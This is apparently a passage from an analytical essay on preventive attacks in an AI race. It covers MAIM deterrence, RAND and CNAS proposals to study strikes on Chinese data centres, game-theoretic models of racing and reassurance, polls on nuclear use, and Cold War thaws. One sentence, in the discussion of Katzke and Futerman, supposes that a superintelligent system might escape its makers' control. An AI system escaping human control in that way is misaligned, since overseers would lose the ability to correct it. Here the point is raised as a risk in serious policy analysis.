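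By these estimates, sabotage works as intended in three cases for every two in which the United States resists. Not all of those two would become wars, since the sabotage might stop at hacking. The estimates are one analyst's judgment, and Delaney notes that the premises affect one another. China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. The United States may also avoid racing openly if it expects to have to back down. In that case deterrence would have worked without an attack, which multiplying the estimates does not capture well.

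Delaney also distinguishes predicting that MAIM will happen from recommending it. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an online post about the strategy, complained that it seemed to present desired outcomes as inevitable in the hope of bringing them about.

Supporters of MAIM should want American data centres built in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and with less than the strongest cybersecurity, so that a worried rival can use hackers instead of missiles. Those who want the United States to race should want it to protect its data centres, spread them out and threaten severe retaliation. The first policy resembles Schelling's point that a state can gain by making itself less dangerous. Any government would be hard to persuade, because the policy leaves a valuable national project open to foreign attack.

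Mazarr and two RAND colleagues raised further objections in an earlier essay. They do not think the threat is credible, because neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked might be able to prevent the attack.

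They also fear that the policy would make a crisis more dangerous. Each side would study the other's AI work for signs of a breakthrough, which could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". This resembles Schelling's problem with warning systems, but it may be worse. A radar operator who waits a few minutes usually learns whether the signal was a bomber, but an analyst who suspects that a foreign laboratory has a dangerous new system may never find out for certain. Meanwhile, each month of waiting could seem to make an attack less likely to succeed.

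### What would make a preventive attack more likely

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash of RAND set out the variables that shape the pressure for preventive war and applied them to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They found that the danger is greatest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and a lasting advantage to whoever gets it first.

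The earlier example of two states dividing 10 shows why these two beliefs matter. Explosive growth raises the value of the future. If the later years are worth 90 instead of 9, war today is worth 44.5 to the declining state, while its rival can still offer only this year's 1. A lasting lead means the declining state never recovers its share. If the later years are worth 9 but the lead lasts only while the first 2 of that 9 is divided, the states are then equal again and split the remaining 7 evenly. The declining state can then expect up to 4.5 from peace, with 3.5 later and up to 1 now. This is more than the 4 it would get from war, so peace is possible.

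Leaders also have to believe that an attack would work. Sabotage that delays a project by a few months does little against a danger expected to last for decades, and it might convince the victim to try harder, as Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor may have done in Iraq. A state that expects to need repeated attacks has to weigh the burden of all of them, not just the first.

Some people close to governments already hold the dangerous beliefs, or at least take them seriously. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, states that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". Jim Mitre of RAND more cautiously told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might bring a significant first-mover advantage through the sudden appearance of a "decisive wonder weapon", according to The Washington Times (2025).

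*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises in which participants had to advise the US government after the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage called for a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is evidence about advisers in an exercise, not leaders in a crisis, but it suggests that the belief could weaken the checks that might catch a mistake.

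The newsletter Import AI points out that, given Burdette and Demelash's finding, telling leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare but could also persuade them that they have to attack a rival. Keeping them ignorant is a poor solution, since they might learn the same thing later and in a hurry. It may be safer to tell them early, along with the reasons to doubt that one country could keep a large lead.

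### The proposal to plan for strikes on Chinese data centres

The American debate has since turned to whether the United States should itself attack. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes's report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends an exercise to test "when and how" the country might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wants officials to examine measures including diplomacy, espionage and cyberattacks, as well as military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese system, possibly before China has AGI.

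The United States is months ahead of China in the most advanced AI, but Stokes thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough. At an online event in September, which the South China Morning Post reported, he said that agencies such as the Defense Department should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme action. They would also have to decide which sites to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. He calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

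The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, is more alarming than the recommendation itself, which is to study intervention. Stokes also wants Washington to open diplomatic channels with China on AI. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking data centres because of how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness". But a plan for a preventive attack can have effects even if nobody carries it out. An article on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网 (2026) accepted that a think tank does not speak for the US government, but argued that openly discussing such strikes was enough to poison the atmosphere.

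Iran has already attacked data centres in war, bombing Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But neither country has nuclear weapons, so the attacks are weak evidence of whether a government would risk the same against China.

Stokes's own analysis also weakens the case for a strike. His report concludes that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate the world. It would have to turn the technology into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, and it might sometimes fail. If that is right, the United States would have time to respond to a Chinese breakthrough, and Stokes recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if one happens. Stealing it would be a hostile act, but it would be much less likely than bombing to start a nuclear war.

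The kind of exercise he proposes could be useful if it showed officials how little they would know when they had to decide. But it could also give China a reason to hide or bury its data centres, which would make American intelligence worse and leave Washington more afraid of a secret breakthrough.

### Surviving a rival's lead

Other RAND researchers would rather make a rival's progress less frightening than threaten to stop it. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will come from many small steps and will arrive in some fields long before others. Even a brilliant scientific idea would need testing, and a factory would need time to make a new product. He therefore doubts that the United States or China will face a single moment when it must attack or submit. He writes that neither government seems to expect one so far.

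Mazarr calls his alternative "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so the United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would make itself harder to hurt by dispersing its data centres, protecting power and water supplies against cyberattack, and keeping enough ways of retaliating that no attacker could expect to escape punishment.

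Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The United States would protect its AI industry from disruption and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals produced them. The strategy is not meant to win the race to AGI or to slow it down. They take the idea from the changes that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

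The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a well-protected data centre, unlike a hidden missile submarine, lets its owner keep working towards a decisive advantage without interruption. A fearful rival might therefore see it much as Soviet planners could see a large field of American missile silos. The plan works better if both countries can also protect themselves against whatever the other's AI might produce, especially an attack on their nuclear forces.

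Mazarr's approach also depends on how fast AI improves. He accepts that the situation could change if a single, profound threshold forced one side to consider strategic defeat. Resilience would still be worth having then, but rivals might break their promises of restraint.

The commitment problem is less severe if being first brings smaller rewards than many people expect, because a state that cannot use its lead to impose its will on others has less need to convince them that it won't. Several contributors to a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, take this view of the rewards for reaching AGI first (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*). Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects AGI to follow the path of earlier innovations that were not weapons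 in themselves, and thinks nuclear weapons are a misleading comparison.

This would make a preventive attack unwise but might not prevent one, because leaders can misjudge the advantage, as they did in 1914. A lead that rivals erase within a few years might also be enough if it allowed a disarming strike in the meantime.

### Whether both sides would prefer restraint

The case for inspection or threats also depends on what each government would do if it were sure its rival had stopped. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* examines the possibility that the United States and China each push ahead because slowing down could give the other a decisive advantage. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing even if it knows its rival will hold back, so trust would not persuade it to stop. Only inspection backed by penalties can change its decision.

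*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a game in which mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding decisive new weapons or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. So does repeating the game, although repetition often helps players cooperate in other settings. The outlook improves only when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as the misuse of AI or a loss of control over it. These could make cooperation worthwhile.

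Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman go further and argue that the race is a problem of trust, in which both sides would prefer that everyone hold back. Governments race because they assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that rational rivals understand this. But if both assumptions are true, the rivals have a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes. A system powerful enough to give that advantage might also escape its makers' control. Even the winner could therefore end up worse off than if there had been no race.

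Suppose each state gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If racing alone is worth 4, each state does better to race whatever its rival does. If the risks of war and lost control reduce the value of racing alone to 2, the decision depends on how much each state trusts its rival to hold back. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 3q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so restraint is better when q is above one half.

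In the first case, inspectors have to catch cheats so that someone can punish them. In the second, neither government wants to race alone, so inspectors may only have to show each that the other has stopped. But a state that opens its laboratories enough to prove it has stopped may also reveal secrets that help its rival catch up or sabotage its work. Katzke and Futerman treat this conflict between openness and security as one of the main obstacles to an agreement.

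The argument works only if governments believe that winning would also endanger the winner. A leader who is confident of controlling superintelligence, and of surviving any sabotage along the way, may still value racing alone at 4. The rival government cannot easily tell which kind of leader it faces, and both kinds would have reason to say they wanted restraint.

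## Whether a few governments matter more than public attitudes

Inspection and threats can hold back governments that have a reason to attack. Another approach is to make governments less willing to attack. Bostrom thinks that changing people's motives would do little against most technologies that could devastate civilization, but could help much more against a safe first strike, because only a few governments' motives would have to change.

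### Why the number of actors matters

Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Some people would do it out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He estimates that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

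Halving the number of attackers makes little difference because nobody knows in advance, even roughly, how destructive such a technology will be. If it lets an average person kill at least a million people, Bostrom thinks it might be about as likely to let that person kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. It could take more than a thousand attacks to devastate civilization if each killed a million people, but only one or two if each killed a billion.

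Suppose 10,000 people would each carry out one attack, and it takes between 1 and 10,000 attacks to devastate civilization. Each factor of ten is equally likely, so there is a one-in-four chance that it takes between 1 and 10 attacks, the same chance that it takes between 10 and 100, and so on. With 10,000 attackers, disaster is certain. Persuading half of them to stop prevents disaster only if it takes more than 5,000 attacks, and the chance of that is about 7.5 percent, which is in Bostrom's range.

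Bostrom makes an exception for technology that is new and still hard to use. If only specialists in a certain kind of biology laboratory could misuse it, screening applicants for those jobs more closely could noticeably reduce the risk for a few years.

Changing attitudes is also a weak remedy when the harm comes from ordinary people who each do a little damage for gain. Bostrom imagines an action that saves anyone who takes it a share of their yearly income, but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 percent might be enough to tempt half of humanity, which would fit how little most people give to global charity. Suppose people became twice as altruistic, so that it took a saving of 2 percent to tempt half of them instead of 1. This would prevent disaster only if the action saved between 1 and 2 percent, because a smaller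 saving would not have tempted half of them before the change and a larger one would still tempt half of them after it.

With a safe first strike, the decision to attack might rest with two superpowers or a handful of states. Bostrom therefore thinks a shift towards peace in even a few of them could be very helpful, especially if they came to regard each other as Finland and Sweden do. He expects this to be difficult, but easier than changing almost everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

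He calls changing preferences only a "useful adjunct" to other measures, one that would give "only very partial protection" unless someone re-engineered human nature worldwide. He compares how many actors would have to change, but not how hard it would be to change each one. A government that fears destruction may have better reasons for its attitude than a person who wants to blow up a city, and may be harder to talk out of it.

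### Many hands inside one state

The argument is simplest if each state is a single actor with a single attitude, but many people inside a state may be able to start a nuclear war. Bostrom cites the former war planner Daniel Ellsberg, who wrote that for a large part of the Cold War the authority to launch American nuclear weapons reached several levels down the chain of command. Even more officers were physically able to launch weapons but lacked the authority. During the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters at one point held all three Soviet "nuclear briefcases", the portable sets that leaders would use to authorize a launch.

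If 100 officers each had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of launching without orders, the chance of at least one such launch in a given year would be about 1 percent. A friendlier president would not change that figure, but locks on the weapons or stricter rules might. Part of the risk therefore depends on how a state controls its forces and not on what its leaders want.

Leaders who want peace also need the support of their own officials. Gorbachev's predecessors kept an offensive posture in Europe partly because they did not want to challenge the military. Successors can reverse a leader's policies, which matters to a rival considering a preventive attack.

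Changing one government's attitude may also not be enough. In Schelling's first model, both states attack if either is erratic enough, so making the steady one steadier would not help. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest if a change in one government's attitude leads the other to change as well.

### How the task grows with the number of rivals

Two states have only one relationship to repair. Three states have three, and nine states, the number that have nuclear weapons today, have 36. In general, n states form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. In the table, each pair is assumed to have a 1 percent chance of war each year, independently of the others.

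| States | Pairs | Chance of at least one war in a year | Chance of at least one war in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 percent | 10 percent |
| 3 | 3 | 3 percent | 26 percent |
| 9 | 36 | 30 percent | 97 percent |

The 1 percent figure is an illustration, but some scholars would consider it too low for the Cold War. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the two superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war. Over 45 years, that implies a risk of at least 1.5 percent a year. Others, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the risk was always very low.

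If a pair of states is safe only when both have changed, persuading a few states in a large group achieves little. Persuading two of the nine states would make only one of the 36 pairs safe. Persuading six would make 15 pairs safe, but the yearly risk would still be about 19 percent.

These figures exaggerate today's problem, because most pairs of nuclear powers are not rivals. Britain and France, for example, have no reason to fear a first strike from each other. If only five of the 36 pairs were dangerous, each with a 1 percent yearly risk, the total would be about 5 percent, and ending one rivalry would cut it to about 4 percent. That is a useful reduction, but in a world with only two nuclear powers, ending their rivalry would remove the whole risk.

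Assuming that each pair's risk is independent could understate or overstate the danger. A war between two states could draw in their allies. But a single crisis could also raise the risk for several pairs at once, so wars would tend to cluster and more years would pass without one. Bostrom's case for working on a few governments is strongest when one or two rivalries account for most of the danger, and it weakens if the decisive technology spreads.

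### Whether the public would object

The opposing view is that governments' choices depend on what their people will accept. If most citizens considered a nuclear attack unthinkable, a leader might not dare order one even if it were safe. Nina Tannenwald and other scholars have argued that a moral taboo of this kind helps explain why no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945.

In a survey experiment reported in *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons. Support depended largely on how useful the weapons would be, and it rose dramatically when they were better than conventional weapons at destroying an important target. Opponents seemed to worry mainly that using them might set a precedent that other states would later follow against the United States or its allies. A disarming strike would prevent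 one rival from following that precedent, although other states still could.

Two of the three researchers, Sagan and Valentino, then asked about a much deadlier attack in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In their scenario, Iran has started a war that has already killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president can order a ground invasion likely to kill another 20,000 US troops, or an air strike on a major Iranian city. According to *When the world's at stake* in War on the Rocks, the strike could be a nuclear attack killing 100,000 civilians, a nuclear attack killing 2 million, or a conventional attack killing 100,000.

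The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that 55.6 percent of respondents preferred the smaller nuclear strike to continuing the invasion, and 47.7 percent preferred the larger one. Just over 59 percent would have supported a president who ordered either strike. Stanford News (2017) quotes Sagan as saying that 60 percent of Americans would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians, a figure based on this second question. The gap of more than 11 points between preference and support for the larger strike suggests that some people would back a decision they would not have made themselves, so a president could count on more support after an attack than earlier polls had shown.

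### A larger test with different losses

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) repeated the Iran scenario with 2,957 American adults. They varied how many US troops would die if the ground war continued, from 100 to 40,000, and in some versions gave no number. In nearly every version, a nuclear strike would reduce these losses to zero. The table compares some of their results with those from 2017.

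| Study | US troops expected to die without a strike | Prefer a strike that kills 100,000 civilians | Prefer a strike that kills 2 million civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan and Valentino | 20,000 | 55.6 percent | 47.7 percent |
| Slovic and colleagues | 40,000 | 50 percent | 35.9 percent |
| Slovic and colleagues | 100 | Over 20 percent | Over 20 percent |
| Slovic and colleagues | No number given | 13.8 percent | 14.8 percent |

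Support was lower than in 2017, even with twice as many American lives at stake. This may not mean that Americans have become more peaceful, because the samples differed. Slovic and colleagues used paid online volunteers and sought equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. They ran the surveys in autumn 2024, before the United States attacked Iran's nuclear programme, so opinion may have changed since.

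Both studies still found that many people would accept a nuclear attack on a city to save their own troops. In the newer study, support rose steadily with the number of Americans at risk. The number of Iranian deaths made little difference until expected American losses reached 8,000. Above that level, more people supported the smaller strike than the larger one, and some said they had compared the two death tolls. One respondent thought that killing 100,000 foreigners to save 40,000 Americans was "ok" but that killing 2 million was not.

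Slovic and colleagues attribute this partly to "psychic numbing", a loss of feeling as the number of victims grows. Deaths of 100,000 and 2 million can feel much alike when people consider them separately, but very different side by side. The researchers later had people choose among both nuclear strikes and the ground war. Adding the smaller strike raised overall support for using a nuclear weapon among people who had first considered only the larger one. Adding the larger strike barely changed overall support among those who had first considered only the smaller one, from 31.6 to 32.2 percent.

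Military staff who prepare a leader's options could have a similar effect without intending to. A plan that kills 100,000 people may look restrained beside one that kills 2 million, even to someone who would have rejected a nuclear attack if the larger plan had been the only option.

They also found that people were more willing to use a nuclear weapon to cut American losses from 8,000 to zero than from 20,000 to 12,000, although it would save 8,000 troops in either case. If people judge nuclear attacks on a rival in the same way, a strike expected to prevent all retaliation could attract more support than one that saved as many lives but left some enemy missiles intact.

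The scenario differs from a safe first strike because Iran has attacked first, the war is already under way, and the United States expects to win whatever it does. Respondents were choosing how to end a war rather than whether to start one, and many might have objected more strongly to an unprovoked attack. Gelpi and Assaf (2020), in *The Trump Taboo Test*, also criticize earlier experiments for using fictitious stories without real political stakes. They based their own on statements Donald Trump made before the 2016 election.

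According to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, Sagan and Valentino's later research found that public attitudes can also shift depending on the arguments in press reports and how those reports present conflicting information. A government that controlled most of the information in a crisis might therefore be able to create some of the support it needed.

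### How far leaders differ from the public

Surveys of ordinary people would be a poor guide to a nuclear crisis if leaders thought very differently. A 2022 article by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared how political elites and members of the public responded to the same experimental treatments. Across 162 pairs of treatments, the two groups responded more similarly than political scientists had tended to assume.

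Kertzer also examined 12 rounds of foreign policy surveys covering 43 years. Elites and the public held different opinions, but many of the differences came from the kinds of people who become elites, not from their expertise. Political elites are more likely to be highly educated men, for example, and other highly educated men often share their views.

This makes it risky to assume that leaders are immune to the biases that Slovic and colleagues found. It also gives little reason to hope that a cautious public would restrain reckless leaders, since both may respond similarly to the same news. But the elites in these experiments were not deciding whether to start a nuclear war. When President Kennedy considered a first strike in 1961, he had far more reason than any survey respondent to care whether some Soviet weapons would survive.

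Differences between individuals may matter more than the average gap between elites and the public. Slovic and colleagues asked about eight attitudes they considered punitive, such as support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. People who held five or more of these attitudes were almost five times as likely to support a nuclear strike as those who held none or one. More than 40 percent of the highly punitive group would have used a nuclear weapon to save only 100 American soldiers.

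Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to support a strike, but most of this gap disappeared among people who were equally punitive. Among the most punitive, 46.9 percent of Republicans and 46.7 percent of Democrats preferred the smaller strike.

If leaders vary as much as these respondents did, a change of leader could greatly alter the danger even if public opinion stayed the same. That supports Bostrom's emphasis on a few decision-makers. But in a democracy voters choose the leader, so the public also greatly influences the risk, although people vote long before any crisis and usually with other issues in mind.

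### When public opinion restrains leaders and when it pushes them

Public opinion is most likely to restrain a government that has time to debate whether to start a war. American officials who favoured preventive war in the early 1950s were often cryptic about it, and experiments by Tomz and Weeks suggest that voters would be especially reluctant to attack a democracy.

Opinion abroad may restrain a government more than opinion at home. An American policy document that Schwartz (2024) quotes predicted that most Americans would back their government in a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, though many would doubt that the war was just. The document predicted that such doubts would be more common in other countries, particularly in Western Europe. A government that depends on allies for bases, trade or arms might take foreign opinion seriously, as Golda Meir did when she decided not to strike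 first in 1973.

Public opinion is more likely to push leaders towards an attack when their own people are dying or seem about to die. In the Iran surveys, support for a nuclear strike was lowest when the story mentioned only political tension and opposition to the war, and it rose when the story said how many soldiers would die. A leader who believed that a rival was about to attack could present a first strike as the only way to save whole cities. Nobody has tested how the public would respond to losses on that scale, but the trend in the surveys gives little reason to expect people to object. Hawkish politicians can add to the pressure by alarming the rival country, as the extremist does in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

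The public has no say once missiles seem to be approaching. A leader might have less than half an hour to decide, and most citizens would not know there was a decision to make. A surprise attack also has to be planned in secret, which can rule out public debate even when the government has months to prepare. A leader might still worry about how people would judge the attack afterwards, but the 2017 survey suggests that an American president could expect many of them to approve.

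The public therefore has its best chance to affect a sudden crisis in the years before it, when voters can influence who will be in charge, how much the country spends on missile submarines, and whether it plans to launch on warning. Bostrom mentions in a note that, more slowly, a slight increase in benevolence among a great many people could make societies more cooperative and more willing to support strong international institutions, though it might not stop any particular government from attacking.

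## Whether rival powers can lower their suspicion in time

Bostrom hopes that a few rivals could come to see each other as Finland and Sweden do. That depends on whether a frightened government can find out that its rival is peaceful. The rival's assurances are weak evidence, because a state that plans to attack has at least as much reason to claim to be peaceful as a state that is, since a trusting victim is easier to surprise. Baliga and Sjöström found that talk can sometimes stop a spiral of fear, but not when striking first brings a large advantage.

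In January 2022 the five nuclear powers recognized by the Nonproliferation Treaty affirmed the statement against nuclear war that Trump, Putin and Xi later repeated in Shenzhen. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine shortly afterwards, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes. Russia gave up nothing by signing, so its signature revealed little about its plans.

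A statement is more believable when the speaker could be punished for making it. In 1946 Maxim Litvinov, a senior Soviet diplomat, privately told an American reporter that Western concessions would lead only to further Soviet demands. The remark, which Jervis cites, was more believable than an official speech because Stalin might have had Litvinov shot for it. A government that wants to show it is peaceful similarly needs to do something that a greedy state would find too risky or damaging to imitate.

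### Kydd's model of reassurance

The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) found that security seekers can reassure each other if they are more willing than greedy states to take risks for the sake of cooperation. There is good reason to expect security seekers to be more willing, because both kinds of state lose the same if they cooperate and a rival takes advantage of them, but only a greedy state also gives up a gain it would have preferred.

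*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) models two states that deal with each other over a first issue and then over the main one. It gives some simple payoffs for the main issue. A security seeker gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperative rival, and for a greedy state these values are reversed. Either kind loses 1 if its rival exploits it and gets 0 if neither cooperates. The first issue has the same payoffs, multiplied by its importance relative to the main one.

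Suppose each state thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that the other is a security seeker. If they went straight to the main issue, a security seeker's expected payoff would be 0 from cooperating and 0.33 from refusing, so two security seekers would fail to cooperate. A concession on an earlier issue can change this. The table shows each kind of state's expected total payoff from both issues, assuming that security seekers concede on the first issue, greedy states do not, and everyone trusts a state that has conceded.

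| Importance of the first issue (main issue = 1) | Security seeker concedes | Security seeker refuses | Greedy state concedes | Greedy state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

A concession on a minor first issue doesn't show that a state only wants security, because a greedy state also does better by conceding and exploiting the trust later. When the first issue is three times as important as the main one, even a security seeker won't risk conceding. A concession reassures the rival if the first issue is between about two-thirds and twice as important as the main one.

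Kydd's most hopeful result is that a gesture of the right size exists however little the states trust each other, although it has to be smaller when trust is lower. If there were a one-in-ten chance that the rival is a security seeker, the first issue, on which the gesture is made, would have to be 20% to 25% as important as the main one.

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's theory with 321 people, almost all students, who played for small sums against strangers. Each player knew their own type but only the odds of their partner's type. As the theory predicts, pairs of security seekers cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. When those stakes were a fifth of the later ones, security seekers made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves. When they were twice as large, the share was nearly 85 percent, and players trusted a cooperative move more.

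But cooperation was much rarer than the model predicts. When players knew their partner had only a one-in-three chance of being a security seeker, pairs of security seekers failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. This is discouraging for states that start out deeply suspicious, because the players faced simpler choices than governments do and could not mistake what their partner had done.

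### Gestures that leave a state exposed

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, objects that a state often has to make itself vulnerable to prove that it is peaceful. If its rival is greedy, that vulnerability may invite an attack.

Montgomery argues that states struggle to reveal their motives safely even in the conditions Jervis thought safest, where defence has the advantage and looks different from attack. Even greedy states buy defensive weapons there because they are the better purchase, so buying them reveals little about a state's motives. A state has to make large concessions before others learn much about them. Montgomery finds that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only when offensive and defensive forces look different and neither has the advantage.

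A safe first strike would make this problem much worse. During most of the Cold War, either superpower could have given up thousands of tanks and still been able to destroy the other with its submarines. If it had misjudged a concession, it might have lost influence or an ally, but it probably would have survived. If a state could no longer be sure of retaliating, the same mistake could lead to its destruction.

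Kydd's model illustrates how much harder reassurance would become. If the chance that the rival is a security seeker stays at one in three, but a state loses 10 instead of 1 when its rival exploits it, the first issue has to be between about 0.095 and 0.105 times as important as the main one. A convincing gesture is still possible, but a government would have to judge its size to within a few percent, and its rival would have to agree with that judgment.

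Some dangerous abilities are also hard to give up a little at a time. A country could scrap a tenth of its missiles in front of inspectors, but it could not easily give up a tenth of an AI system's ability to locate a rival's submarines. It could also claim to have deleted the system while keeping a hidden copy.

### Osgood's small steps

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed starting with steps small enough that the side taking them could survive a mistake. One side publicly announces that it intends to reduce tension and says what modest step it will take and when. It invites the rival to respond but does not make the step depend on a response. It takes the step on schedule, in a way the rival can check, and continues with others for some time even if the rival does nothing. If the rival reciprocates, the next steps can be larger. If the rival tries to take advantage,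 the first side resists firmly and then returns to the plan.

Osgood called the scheme GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One state makes the first move, whereas copying the rival's last move can leave two suspicious states each waiting for the other to begin. He wanted the state that begins to keep its nuclear retaliatory force throughout, so that no single step could threaten its survival.

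Psychologists including Svenn Lindskold tested parts of the scheme in laboratory games during the 1970s. Players generally cooperated more when a partner announced conciliatory moves and then carried them out. These results support Osgood's emphasis on announcing a step and keeping the promise. But the partner usually followed the researchers' script, and players risked only small losses.

Yoder and Haynes's results suggest that starting small has a weakness. Greedy players made more than 40 percent of the cooperative moves when the first stakes were lowest, so a government would be right to infer little from one low-stakes gesture. A long series of gestures is more informative, because a greedy state has to keep making sacrifices to hide its aims, but it takes longer.

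### The thaw of 1963

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers and showed how slowly their leaders communicated. One of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach Washington and be ready for Kennedy to read. In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He also announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not.

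Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the first hotline. On 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this the "Kennedy experiment" and thought it supported the theory that unilateral gestures can reduce tension. The order of events fits Osgood's scheme well, with a public announcement, a modest step and a quick response. Both sides could also detect most atmospheric tests without inspectors, so neither had to rely heavily on the other's honesty.

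There are other explanations. Moscow had reasons to want calmer relations with the West because it was quarrelling with China, which denounced the treaty. Jervis notes that Kennedy had also made clear he would keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, one of Khrushchev's main concerns. He quotes the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, who later said that in 1961 Moscow had overlooked Kennedy's readiness to accept the status quo in Europe. If so, Kennedy's wishes had been compatible with a settlement for some time before the thaw.

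The thaw also did not limit the main weapons, and both countries kept testing underground and adding missiles. Within 16 months of the speech, an assassin had killed Kennedy and Khrushchev's colleagues had removed him from power. The episode shows that rivals can reach a useful agreement within a year of a severe crisis, but it is weak evidence that they can end a rivalry that quickly.

### From Reagan's speech to the Soviet collapse

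The thaw of the 1980s went much further and took much longer. Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983. In January 1984, two months after the war scare of autumn 1983, he stressed the two countries' common interest in peace in a speech, but little changed until Gorbachev came to power in March 1985.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 1985 | Gorbachev stops Soviet nuclear tests. The United States does not join, and the Soviet Union resumes testing in 1987. |
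| September 1986 | In Stockholm, the Soviet Union agrees to let foreign inspectors check military activities on its territory. |
| December 1987 | The two sides agree to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, under intrusive inspection. |
| December 1988 | Gorbachev announces a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops, including 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. |
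| July 1991 | The two sides sign START, a treaty reducing long-range nuclear weapons. |
| September and October 1991 | President George H. W. Bush announces the withdrawal of most short-range nuclear weapons. Gorbachev responds with similar measures eight days later. |

Kydd applied his model to Gorbachev's strategy, and the sequence of Soviet moves fits it fairly well. American officials could dismiss the pause in testing as propaganda, since the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and could resume whenever it liked. The missile treaty was harder to dismiss, because the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States and let American inspectors live outside one of its missile factories. The troop cuts would have especially hampered a country planning to invade Western Europe, because they removed tanks and river-crossing units it would have needed.

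But a large concession does not always reassure. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced a unilateral cut of 1.2 million troops, more than twice Gorbachev's, but it did little to reduce Western suspicion. He also boasted that nuclear missiles had made the troops less necessary, so Western governments could see the cut as a change in weapons rather than intentions. He suspended it in 1961 during the Berlin crisis. Montgomery uses both leaders' policies as test cases.

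Many scholars attribute Gorbachev's concessions mainly to economic weakness. The Soviet economy was stagnating, and the armed forces took a very large share of its output. This would explain why he wanted to spend less on arms, but it does not explain as well why he accepted inspectors or let Eastern Europe's communist governments fall. His predecessors had faced many of the same economic problems and made few such concessions.

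Others credit American pressure, including Reagan's military build-up and his plan for a missile shield. Jervis describes a darker version of this argument, in which Washington made no concessions in return for Gorbachev's and kept demanding more until the Soviet Union dissolved. The United States did give up some weapons, through the missile treaty and Bush's withdrawals in 1991. But a Chinese leader who accepts the darker version might conclude that reassuring Washington could lead to the collapse of their own state.

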